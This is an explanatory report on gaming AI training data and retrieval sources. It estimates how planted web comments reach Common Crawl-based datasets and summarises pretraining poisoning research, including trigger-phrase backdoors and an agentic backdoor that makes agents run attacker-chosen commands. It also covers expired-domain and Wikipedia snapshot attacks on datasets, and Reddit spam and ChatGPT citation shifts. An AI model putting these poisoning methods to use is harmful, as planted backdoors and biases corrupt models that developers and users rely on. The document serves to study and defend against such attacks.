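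The inclusion probability is the chance that a planted text ends up in the training set. Graf and colleagues start from a random page in Common Crawl and multiply three figures:

1. Comments appear on 3.4% of pages. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from the December 2025 crawl for signs of a comment system.
2. Text extraction keeps 71.9% of the comments. To avoid posting on real websites, the researchers replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages. They then ran the program that Dolma 3 uses to turn pages into plain text, which drops menus and other clutter.
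3. Dolma 3's filters keep 5.5% of the pages that are left.

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The result is 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Most of the failures are pages that have no comments. Once a comment is on a page, it has about a 4% chance of reaching the training set.

The 5.5% is itself the product of three filters:

| Filter | What it looks at | Share of remaining pages that pass |
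|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | Blocked sites, length, repetition, odd symbols | 28.8% |
| Language | Whether the page is in English | 40.4% |
| Quality | A classifier's score, with a cutoff for each topic | 47.1% |

Most of these tests have little to do with the planted comment. Pages with planted comments passed the first two filters about 12% of the time. When the Allen Institute processed all of Common Crawl for *Olmo 3*, 15% of the documents (38.7 billion of 252.6 billion) remained at roughly the same stage. Pages with their original comments passed all three of Graf and colleagues' filters 7.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 5.5% for pages with planted comments.

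Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. The first figure is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while the second is a share of the dataset after most pages were removed. Measured the same way, pages with comments would exceed Wikipedia by much more than a factor of two. But the 0.13% assumes a planted comment on every page that has comments, which would mean billions of comments. The comparison therefore shows how much of the training data strangers can write on, but gives little indication of how much of it one attacker could change.

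### How many pages an attacker would need

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The planted documents taught the models a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. Here, the models would answer the phrase with gibberish.

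The backdoor failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 in models of every size tested. Its success depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text, which for 250 documents ranged from 0.0035% for the smallest models to 0.00016% for the largest.

Graf and colleagues combine this result with their own:

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 planted documents into the training set. Only about 6,500 of those pages would have comments. The researchers think automated commenting could handle this, and suggest a range of 100,000 to a million pages in case the chance of inclusion is lower than they estimate.

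The inclusion probability may well be lower. The researchers detected comments on 3.4% of pages but did not check that all of these pages accept new ones. In a table in their appendix, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. That table must describe a different sample, because its totals are larger, but if the same share held for the main sample, the inclusion probability for an attacker without accounts would be about 0.03%, and the attacker would need more than 800,000 pages.

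The formula also leaves out spam filters and moderators, which have been removing automated comments from blogs for two decades. It assumes that the crawler visits after the comment appears. Removing duplicates made no difference in Graf and colleagues' sample, but it cut Olmo 3's collection by 75%. That collection combined 104 crawls, so it must have contained many pages several times, and the copy that was kept could predate the comment. On the other hand, Dolma 3 repeats its highest-rated pages up to seven times, and an attacker could choose pages deliberately rather than at random.

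A more basic problem with the 190,000 figure is that it combines two different kinds of text. Souly and colleagues used documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, with much of the text gibberish, while a 37.5-word comment is roughly 50 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 such comments would change a model.

### Why ordinary prose gets through

Quality filters stop some planted text. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) wanted to help dataset owners prove that somebody had trained a model on their data. They used a computer to search for strings of text that would teach a model a secret response without containing that response. The method worked when less than 0.005% of the training tokens came from these strings, but the strings look like jumbled pieces of words, and a standard quality classifier from Nvidia rated every one as low quality.

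A quality classifier can easily detect jumbled text, but it is unlikely to reject a normal page because of one fluent comment, and it does not check whether the comment is true. One of the test comments used by Graf and colleagues claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page containing it passed every filter.

The researchers also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using results from the public filters as feedback. The revised comments did not survive filtering significantly more often, probably because the classifier scores the whole page and the comment is a small part of it.

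Someone who controls an entire page has more influence over the score. In Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's test of Wikipedia-style rewriting, between 5% and just over 7% of pages went from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. Public filters therefore seem more useful to a website's owner than to a visitor who leaves a comment.

Some developers also use a language model to paraphrase web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues planted several kinds of text in about 1,200 documents that had passed the filters, then checked what remained of it after paraphrasing.

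| Planted text | What had to survive | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger phrase | The phrase and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| An instruction repeated word for word | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger phrase | The phrase | 6.7% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger phrase | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

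Paraphrasing preserves meaning, so it removes strange strings but leaves most of the advertising. It would remove almost all gibberish like that used by Souly and colleagues, which is the kind known to work with 250 documents.

Ordinary advertisements turned out not to work as a way to plant text. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million automated advertising slots on 330,567 pages and found no text advertisements, because Common Crawl saves a page before the scripts that fetch the advertisements have run. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose contents a crawler cannot read as part of the page.

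### What planted text does to a model

A company trying to influence a model would probably want it to favour the company's brand. Graf and colleagues tested this with three pairs of competitors: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3 mixed with short passages favouring one company in a pair. The passages made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens.

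The researchers then gave each model pairs of sentences that differed only in the company names, and recorded which sentence the model assigned a higher probability to. For a model trained without planted text, this was the sentence naming the favoured company a little over half the time. Finally, they put the models through instruction tuning, a later stage in which a model learns to follow requests from examples the developer has selected, none of which contained planted text.

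The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a poisoned model preferred the chosen company than a clean model of the same size did.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% | Before tuning, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
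| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Each score comes from only 20 test items per pair of companies, so a remaining effect of two or three points may be chance. These figures are for passages written as labelled conversations between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily find. Passages without labels worked about as well before tuning, but tuning removed nearly all of their effect in the two largest models.

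The results before tuning fit Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training data. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a given rate of planted text, a larger model trained on more of it. The smallest model shifted by 9.5 points after training on roughly 260,000 planted tokens, a rate of 0.01%, and the largest shifted by 11.2 points after training on about 520,000, a rate of 0.001%. With ten times as much planted text, the shifts were 18.6 and 18.7 points.

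These amounts would take far more than 250 comments. At 50 tokens each, 520,000 tokens is about 10,000 comments in the finished dataset. If each page tried has a 0.13% chance of yielding an included comment, a spammer would have to try about 8 million pages, and tuning would then remove most of the effect. On this evidence, comment spam looks like a poor way to promote a brand through pretraining.

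#### When the effect survives tuning

Other experiments found more lasting effects. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted. They tried four attacks and put the models through two kinds of tuning. Three of the attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards:

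- answering a trigger phrase with gibberish
- revealing the private instructions a model had received
- preferring one product, or one wrong fact, over the alternative

The fourth, which was meant to switch off a model's safety training, did not. The gibberish attack even survived at a rate of 0.001%.

The product preferences survived in 2024, but similar ones nearly vanished in 2026. The two teams used different models, tuning data and amounts of planted text, so it is unclear why their results differed.

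The newest experiment, from October 2026, concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, again with 0.1% planted text. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command the attacker chose. It survived instruction tuning, tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

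With the more effective of two types of trigger, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle size and 13.1% for the smallest. With the other type, the largest agent reached only 10.5%. At a rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the less effective trigger still worked on 1.4% of requests, though this figure comes from a single training run.

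Hu and colleagues found that larger models retain planted behaviour better, while Graf and colleagues found the opposite. The results may differ because the attackers planted different things. Tuning on ordinary conversations affects how a model talks about everything, including cars and vaccines, but nothing in it trains the model to stop responding to a trigger that the conversations never contain. Hu and colleagues also counted a success if any of 32 attempts worked. This is a sensible measure of danger, but it produces higher figures than a single attempt would.

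All these models are small compared with commercial ones. Hu and colleagues expect the largest models to be at least as vulnerable, but nobody outside the big labs can afford to test this.

### Attacks on Wikipedia and image datasets

Earlier research on data poisoning focused on sources that developers were known to use. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, first published in 2023, described one weakness in Wikipedia and another in large image datasets.

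Developers train on downloaded copies of Wikipedia, which the site makes twice a month, rather than on the live pages. A bad edit stays in a copy even if a volunteer undoes it on the site an hour later. The researchers calculated that an attacker who timed edits to the copying could have planted text in 6.5% of the articles in a copy of the English edition. For 35 other languages, the figure ranged from about 1% to 25%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they noted that bans and limits on how fast one person can edit would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

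The reach of such an attack depends on how much weight developers give Wikipedia. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues calculated that it could poison 0.27% of the training data for an earlier Olmo model, because Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of that data. Wikipedia makes up only 0.04% of the initial mixture for Olmo 3, so poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would affect about 0.0026% of the mixture, roughly a hundredth of the earlier share. That is still more than ten times the share that Souly and colleagues needed to poison their largest model.

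The second weakness was in large image datasets. Many consist of captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. If a website's owner lets its domain expire, anyone can buy it and put different pictures there. People who trust the dataset then download pictures that its maintainers never saw. In 2022 and 2023 the researchers checked how much of ten datasets was exposed in this way, and the table shows six of them.

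| Dataset | Released | Pictures on expired sites | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

An attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because it had taken nearly a year to collect and some domains had already expired. To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought a few of the expired domains and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

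A small amount of planted data was enough to do damage. In a local test, the researchers replaced 1,000 of the roughly 400 million pictures in LAION-400M. The resulting model misidentified a chosen picture as they intended 60% of the time.

These figures describe the situation before the researchers warned the maintainers. Six of the datasets now publish a digital fingerprint of every picture, and the most popular download program can reject pictures that do not match. The check also discards many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or recompress them. Of the 2.9 million pictures in the older Conceptual Captions dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their fingerprints. Three datasets released after the warning came without fingerprints.

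For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed holding each copy for a day to add volunteers' corrections. They estimated that the delay would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50%, the level after five minutes, to 90%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report any change to the copies.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

The experiments show that planted text can change a model if it reaches the training set, and the simulations suggest that some of it would get in. There is much less evidence that anyone has done this in practice. The 2023 researchers searched two image datasets for sites that had changed both their owner and their pictures. They found one, owned by a domain-name trader, which showed an advertisement in place of every picture.

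The best evidence of real planted text comes from tools that opponents of AI use against AI crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 Reddit communities and traced the output of three of these tools. Two are tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. The third supplies text and code with deliberate errors. Common Crawl had stored 564 different documents from these tools, and one tarpit page had reached FineWeb, a public training dataset.

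The faulty code also passed a public set of filters for training code almost as often as real code did (93.6% versus 95.0%), even though about two-thirds of the samples contained invented facts, broken logic or similar defects. Yage Zhang and colleagues conclude that the filters check a document's form but not whether it is correct.

These tools count as data poisoning, or at least as attempts to waste a crawler's time, but they don't game a trusted source. Their users put the output on their own sites to harm AI developers or keep them away, and have nothing to sell. One page in FineWeb is far too little to matter. The propagandists behind the Pravda network may have a better chance because they publish so much, though the chatbot tests did not measure this.

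There seems to be no public case of a seller or propagandist who demonstrably changed a released model through its pretraining data. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because outsiders cannot search the leading labs' training data and a backdoor is hard to find without knowing its trigger. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained scored as well as clean ones on standard tests and almost never misbehaved without the trigger. A planted preference for a brand has no trigger and would be easier to observe, but it would look the same as one the model had learned from honest customers.

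### From posting to a released model

The delay between posting a text and its appearance in a model is the time a crawler takes to reach it plus the time the developer takes to filter the data, train the model and release it.

Planted text can be crawled soon after it goes online. The developer of the tarpit Nepenthes released it in January 2025, and the Nepenthes page in FineWeb dates from a crawl in early 2025. Common Crawl publishes a new archive roughly every month, though it does not revisit every page each time.

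The second part of the delay, between collecting the text and announcing the model, is much longer. The newest web pages in Olmo 3's training data are from the end of 2024, and the paper describing the model appeared about a year later, in December 2025. OpenAI seems to have stopped collecting links for GPT-2 at the end of 2017, since the enlarged version of the dataset continues from January 2018. It announced the model about 14 months later, in February 2019.

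Text planted just before a model's last crawl takes about a year to reach the released model. If it is planted just after the crawl, it has to wait for the developer's next one. For a developer that collects data once a year, the delay is between one and two years. This is a rough estimate from two models, and a large company with its own crawler may be faster. Planted text can reach a model through live retrieval in less than an hour.

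For pretraining, the lag between a source getting extra weight and being gamed cannot be calculated, because no commercial case has been documented. One reason for the lack of cases may be that a marketer would have to wait a year or more for a result, and might have a different product to sell by then.

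## What happens once gaming is noticed

Once people notice gaming, the source can remove the planted text, or search engines and AI companies can give the source less weight. Reddit increased its removals in 2026. ChatGPT's citations of Reddit have collapsed twice, though nobody outside OpenAI knows whether gaming contributed.

### Reddit's clean-up

Reddit's volunteer moderators enforce the rules of their own communities, and paid staff, called admins, enforce the rules of the whole site. Both groups rely heavily on software. The company has published several counts of the result:

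| What Reddit counts | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| New posts and comments | 2.2 billion | July to December 2025 |
| Removals, plus deletions by the authors themselves | 154.2 million | July to December 2025 |
| Removals by volunteer moderators | Over 81 million | July to December 2025 |
| "Spammy" posts and comments caught | 25,000 a day | January to March 2026 |
| Account removals | About 100,000 a day | Reported in March 2026 |
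| Spam views blocked | Up to 23 million a day | Reported in June 2026 |
| Fake votes cancelled | Nearly 2 million a day | Reported in June 2026 |

The 2025 figures come from Reddit's summary of its latest twice-yearly transparency report. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, gave the view and vote figures in an anniversary post that PPC Land (2026) covered.

Volunteers do far more of this work than the 25,000 figure reflects. In the second half of 2025 they removed about 440,000 posts and comments a day, many of them for being off topic or in the wrong format. Automated tools made 68.6% of these removals, and people made the other 138,000 or so a day. Even that understates the work, because no count includes the suspicious comments that moderators read and decide to keep.

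Reddit also made doubtful accounts harder to check in 2025, when it let members hide the posting history that moderators had relied on. PPC Land reports that moderators saw bot farms using the feature to avoid detection. Reddit's own systems still work on accounts with hidden histories.

On 25 March 2026, Reddit began asking the owners of some accounts to prove they are human. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) explains that Reddit asks only when an account's activity, or a technical signal such as its posting speed, suggests a bot. The owner can respond with a passkey or Face ID, for example, and some countries and US states require a government ID. Reddit also requires automated accounts to register and bans using scripts or AI to create accounts in bulk.

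These measures make it harder to run a thousand unattended accounts, but they do little against astroturfing by people. A freelancer paid to praise a skincare spray is a person and would pass the check. Using AI to write the praise would not break Reddit's rules.

Novaknown gives the example of researchers at the University of Zurich who secretly tested AI persuasion on the debate forum r/changemyview. Over about four months, their accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments, some posing as invented people such as a rape victim. Members credited the comments with changing their minds 137 times. The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them. Novaknown argues that the accounts would have passed today's check because each had a researcher behind it. That seems likely, though the experiment predates the check.

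### Why removals do not show what remains

A count of removals covers only the spam that somebody recognised. If Reddit catches C items a day, and these are a fraction *d* of all the spam, the amount it misses is

C × (1 − *d*) / *d*

If Reddit catches 25,000 spam items a day, it would miss about 2,800 a day at a 90% catch rate, 25,000 at 50%, and 225,000 at 10%. Reddit has not published its catch rate and would have trouble measuring it.

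A rising count is equally hard to interpret, because it can rise while the number of items missed either falls or grows. Suppose Reddit caught 20,000 of 40,000 items a day last year and catches 25,000 now. The number missed has fallen from 20,000 to 15,000 if the total is still 40,000, but has risen to 25,000 if the total has grown to 50,000.

A fall in removals is also hard to interpret, because spam may have become rarer or sellers may have become better at hiding it. TorrentFreak reported more than 158 million removals for the first half of 2025, slightly more than the total for the second half.

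Reddit also says users now see 20% less spam. This is a more useful measure, because one planted comment at the top of a popular thread does more harm than a hundred that nobody reads. Reports disagree about which earlier period Reddit used for comparison. The Star says exposure in the first quarter of 2026 was 20% lower than a year earlier, while Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* compares it with the previous three months. Like the counts, the figure leaves out spam that Reddit never identifies. It also leaves out anyone who reads a planted recommendation in a chatbot's answer without opening Reddit.

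Prices might be a better guide to enforcement, since the price of a comment that stays up should rise as removal becomes more likely. On 2 November 2026, Novaknown found upvotes on sale for 2 cents each, comments from old accounts for 20 cents, and an account registered in 2022 for 56 cents. Those prices suggest that votes, comments and accounts are still cheap. They do not show how many of the votes Reddit later cancels, and a single day's prices cannot show a trend.

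Estimates of AI-written text don't measure gaming, because people can write honest posts with AI and dishonest ones without it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, ran a detector on posts from January 2022 to October 2024. The share it flagged as AI-written rose from 1.3% to 2.5% on Reddit, from 2.1% to 39% on Quora and from 1.8% to 37% on the blogging site Medium. The 1.3% for Reddit predates ChatGPT, so much of the later 2.5% may be false alarms. The figures are also two years old, and newer models may be harder to detect.

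Repetitive posting does not prove that an account is a bot. Graham and Carlon (2026), in *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot*, point out that people also post repetitively by hand, for their own purposes. A filter that treats repetition as proof of automation will therefore catch some of these people.

### A test on knife forums

Even with thousands of comments, an outsider may be unable to tell paid praise from enthusiasm. Peter Vijeh, in *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, looked for signs of paid promotion in 51,129 comments from six knife subreddits. Vijeh runs a website for knife collectors and often relies on Reddit when choosing a knife. The test had four steps:

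1. A small language model found the brand names in each comment.
2. A search for phrases such as "should I buy" picked out the buying threads, where a recommendation is most likely to lead to a sale.
3. Vijeh scored the 987 authors with at least ten comments on how often they named a brand, giving more weight to authors who kept naming the same one. The top 5%, or 49 accounts, became the group to examine.
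4. To find out how many mentions this group would write in buying threads by chance, a program shuffled the authors' names among all the brand mentions 1,000 times.

The 49 accounts wrote 11.3% of the 1,471 brand mentions in buying threads, compared with 7.9% expected by chance, a difference of about 50 mentions. For one brand of chef's knife, they wrote 31% of the mentions, compared with an expected 8%.

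This pattern could come from a company paying a few accounts to recommend its knives, a few devoted fans, or an employee posting in their free time. Vijeh therefore examined the accounts' full histories, since new accounts that wrote only about knives would have looked suspicious. The histories typically went back 4.5 years and covered 66 subreddits, much like those of a comparison group.

That makes a crude campaign unlikely, but the accounts could still be paid, since agencies also use old accounts with varied histories. One seller that Vijeh found charged $9.99 for a comment from a "real, aged" account, or $699.99 for a hundred. Vijeh concludes that the data show concentration but not who paid for it. Identifying the payer would take other evidence, such as an invoice, an agency claiming credit, or login records that only Reddit has.

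The first version of the test, which used 21,673 comments, had found no clear difference. The group's share was 7.6%, compared with 7.1% expected by chance. Vijeh's program had saved most threads soon after they began, before the recommendations arrived. The difference appeared only after the program returned to 3,607 posts that were more than two days old. A moderator who checks a thread once, when it is new, could miss planted comments for the same reason.

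### Two falls in ChatGPT's citations

ChatGPT had increased its use of Reddit shortly before the first fall. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Sending 52% Less Referral Traffic (Do You See That?)* reported an analyst's finding that Reddit citations had risen by 87% from 23 July 2025. Wikipedia's share had reached nearly 13%. The shift began before OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, so the analyst suggested in MarTech's *ChatGPT traffic to websites is down 52% in a month* that OpenAI had changed the weights manually.

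In September 2025 several tracking companies saw Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations collapse within a few weeks. Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* reports that Kevin Indig, a marketing adviser, suspected the cause was a limit Google had put on automated tools around 10 September. Reddit threads often appear deep in Google's results, so a company that sold those results to OpenAI would have found fewer threads after the change. Indig called this explanation likely but not certain.

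The share later recovered. Promptwatch had put it at 3.2% in a comparison of social networks in September 2025, and it averaged 3.83% in the three weeks to 7 August 2026 before falling again. Brandlight, another company that tracks AI answers, published its own measurements in *The August Citation Shift* (2026).

| Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations | Promptwatch | Brandlight |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.83% (18 July to 7 August) | 1.94% (9 August) |
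| After | 0.52% (14 to 17 August) | 0.21% (16 August) |
| Relative fall | 86.4% | 88.9% |

The levels differ because the two companies ask ChatGPT different questions. Brandlight's figures cover only consumer goods, hospitality and health insurance. Promptwatch had warned that a fault in its data collection might explain the fall, but Brandlight's similar result makes that less likely. Both companies still called the size of the fall provisional. They sell tracking to marketers, so they stand to gain somewhat from dramatic changes.

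Part of the fall in Reddit's share that Brandlight reported came from a 64.5% rise in ChatGPT's total citations that week. This would have reduced Reddit's share even if its number of citations had not changed, but that number also fell by 81%, from 1,408 to 270.

In Promptwatch's daily data, the share dropped from just under 4% to around 2.5% on 8 August, then to below 1% on 14 August. ChatGPT also began searching differently on 8 August. The proportion of its background searches restricted to a single website jumped from 0.37% to 16.8% in a day, and the average number of searches per answer rose from 1.08 to 1.83. This could explain the first drop, but Search Engine Journal notes that the new search pattern then stayed stable, so it does not explain the larger drop six days later.

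Willison (2026) points out in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale* that the change in searches came two days after OpenAI announced an update to make its GPT-5.6 Sol model "more reliable with facts". That might mean relying less on anonymous comments, but OpenAI did not mention Reddit.

OpenAI had not blocked Reddit. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT searched one subreddit for posts up to ten years old and took six of its eight citations from it.

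Other AI products changed less. Promptwatch found that Reddit citations fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and 31% in its AI Mode. Brandlight concluded that only ChatGPT had moved away from Reddit, but for Google it relied on the total number of citations, which could stay steady even if Reddit's share fell.

### Was gaming the reason?

The timing of the August fall fits a response to gaming. It came about two months after r/biohackers restricted posts about peptides, and about a month after Reddit announced its crackdown on marketing aimed at AI. But OpenAI has not said it was reacting to either, and nobody has published other evidence of a link.

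Large swings in ChatGPT's citations are also common, so some would follow news about spam by chance. In a study of five countries, seoClarity, another tracking company, measured drops on 8 March and 19 April 2026 and a rebound in May. According to Sistrix, ChatGPT switched to a newer model on 23 May, which changed the sources it cited and reduced the average number per answer from 30.9 to 28.4. In November Crowe reported the collapse in citations of major publishers.

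If OpenAI was reacting to planted recommendations, Reddit should have lost more citations in answers about products than in answers about, say, history. Brandlight's ChatGPT figures don't allow that comparison because they cover three industries that all sell things. Reddit lost between 85% and 95% of its share in each.

Sellers will care how long the weight stays low, though they may not care why it fell. The September 2025 fall had reversed by the following summer, and comments planted before that fall could have become useful again without further work. A temporary cut is therefore a weak deterrent. It is unclear whether Reddit's share has recovered since August 2026.

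### Open penalties and quiet ones

Google has been more open about one kind of withdrawal. In March 2024 it announced a policy against site reputation abuse, in which a well-ranked website publishes another company's pages mainly so they can benefit from its ranking. A typical example is a newspaper that lets an outside firm run a coupon section under its name. Google began enforcing the policy that May, and in November 2024 it clarified that a publisher's involvement in such pages would not excuse them.

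The policy also affected publishers who saw nothing wrong with these arrangements. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was unfairly demoting news sites that carry content from commercial partners. The Commission was concerned that the policy interfered with a common and legitimate way for publishers to earn money. Google defends the policy as protection against spam.

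A public rule lets honest publishers comply with it or challenge it, but it also shows spammers what will still go unpunished. There was no published rule that companies could consult, or penalty they could appeal, when they lost ChatGPT citations in August.

ChatGPT also seems to have reduced the weight of "best of" lists, again without an announcement. Companies often publish lists of the best products or agencies in their field and put themselves first. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, analysed more than 2 million citations and found that ChatGPT cited 30% fewer lists in January 2026 than in December 2025. The figure appears to cover lists in general, so honest ones may have lost citations too. The trick still worked in February, when Thomas Germain's list of hot-dog-eating journalists fooled ChatGPT.

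A Google penalty might also reduce a site's influence on chatbots, since many of them depend on search results. Lily Ray, in *Are Citations in AI Search Affected by Google Organic Visibility Changes?*, expected this for most AI products and set out to test it on 11 sites that had lost much of their Google visibility. Losing influence on chatbots need not hurt a site's Google rankings, since the publishers in Crowe's article kept theirs.

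### Where sellers go next

When Reddit lost citations in August, some other social networks gained them. Brandlight compared the number of citations on 9 and 16 August across ten industries and several AI products:

| Network | Change in citations |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | +33.7% |
| Medium | +30.0% |
| Lemon8 | +18.1% |
| Instagram | +12.4% |
| YouTube | −12.5% |
| Quora | −17.3% |
| Reddit | −30.1% |

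The figures for Medium and for Lemon8, a lifestyle app, each come from a single industry. Brandlight says LinkedIn and Instagram took Reddit's place, but their gains were smaller than the percentages suggest. LinkedIn had 0.3% of ChatGPT's citations in Promptwatch's September 2025 comparison. An increase of a third would add 0.1 percentage points, while Reddit lost 3.3. Most of Reddit's lost share probably went to ordinary websites.

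Marketers hear about such changes quickly. Brandlight published its study the same month and called the lost Reddit citations "a slot that you can compete for", in effect advising brands to seek citations on the other networks that now get more weight. Steve Rubel of the public relations firm Burson, by contrast, told Axios that brands should not rely on any single source.

It is less clear how quickly manipulation follows. The marketers who promoted Reddit spam in 2024 were already recommending LinkedIn too, so sellers seem to add new sources without dropping old ones. This makes sense if a post costs little and the old source may regain its weight. Blog spammers likewise kept posting long after the nofollow tag removed the ranking benefit of their links.

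On Reddit, the first documented gaming came three to six months after Google's ranking change. At that pace, the first cases traceable to LinkedIn's August gain would appear between November 2026 and February 2027. LinkedIn's existing spam will make such cases hard to identify, and the gain may be too small to attract much more spam.

### What honest contributors lose

If ChatGPT cites all Reddit content 86% less, honest contributors lose the same share of their exposure as sellers do, and the remaining citations are no more trustworthy than before. Those citations become more trustworthy only if sellers respond by planting fewer posts, which sellers have little reason to do while Google still ranks the same threads.

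Clean-up also affects honest members. On r/biohackers, someone with a question about a prescribed hormone must now ask it in a weekly thread, where fewer people may find the answer later. On r/loseit, a filter that holds back posts naming a suspect brand can also hold back posts from genuine customers, whether satisfied or angry.

Contributors may also be losing readers to the AI products that use their answers. Southern (2026) reports in *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'* that visits to Reddit from search engines are falling and that Huffman, the CEO, mainly blames Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. According to Everything-PR's *Reddit Logged-In Only Plan* (2026), these visits fell by an average of more than 1 million a week in October. Huffman also thinks Google now ranks Reddit's machine-translated pages lower.

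On 29 October 2026, Reddit announced that people would have to log in to read most of the site, starting with tests outside the United States before the end of the year. The homepage will stay open to everyone (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*). Reddit wants more engagement, better-targeted advertising and more control over its data. Everything-PR did not report planted comments as one of the reasons.

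The login requirement could still affect gaming. Huffman says most scraping happens without an account, so AI companies without a licence would find it harder to read Reddit, and comments written to influence their products would be less effective. Google has a licence and, according to Huffman, crawls the site as heavily as ever, so comments written to influence Google may still work. The effect on people who answer strangers' questions depends on how much of a thread visitors can read without an account, which Reddit had not decided when it announced the plan.

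## Choosing quality filters and trust signals that hold up

If developers of a training set or retrieval system drop a source because people are gaming it, they also lose its honest contributors, and sellers will start gaming whatever replaces it. Developers can instead look for signals that are hard to fake, and give each one less weight than it seems to deserve.

### What fakes cost

Many sites ask new users to confirm a phone number, which is supposed to show that a person is opening the account. Sellers with banks of SIM cards will pass this check for a fee. In the year to July 2025, the average fee was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, 26 cents in the United States and 8 cents in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards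 and to rules that require photo ID. A low price doesn't guarantee a working account. The team's attempts to verify fake American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another.

A high price in one country helps only if readers can see where an account comes from. Telegram and WhatsApp tie accounts to visible phone numbers, so anyone posing as a local needs a local number. Account prices on those two apps rose by 12% and 15% before national elections. On Facebook, an account registered in Russia can post about American politics and few readers will notice where it was registered.

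Likes and comments cost even less than accounts. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, which tracks these prices, cites a study by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in which €10 bought 10,000 likes or 200 comments. The index has no figure for Reddit, so the Reddit prices below are from Novaknown, which found them in November 2026.

The table compares seven signals. The last column is mostly a judgement, not a measurement.

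| Signal | What it measures | Cost of faking it | Whom it wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Whether readers liked a post | About 2 cents per vote on Reddit | People who answer late, or write about subjects few others follow |
| Account age | When somebody opened the account | 56 cents for a four-year-old Reddit account | Newcomers, and people who open a fresh account to ask something private |
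| Inbound links | Whether other sites refer to a page | Almost nothing in open comment forms, more on edited sites | New and little-known sites |
| Resemblance to a trusted source | Style and subject | One rewrite by a chatbot | Informal writers, speakers of dialects, people describing their own experience |
| Editorial review | What a reviewer thinks of the text | A paid editor, or months of useful work to gain trust | People whose subject has no established sources |
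| Proof of personhood | Whether a human controls the account | From a few cents for a phone check to a freelancer's fee | People without a suitable phone or ID, or with a reason to stay anonymous |
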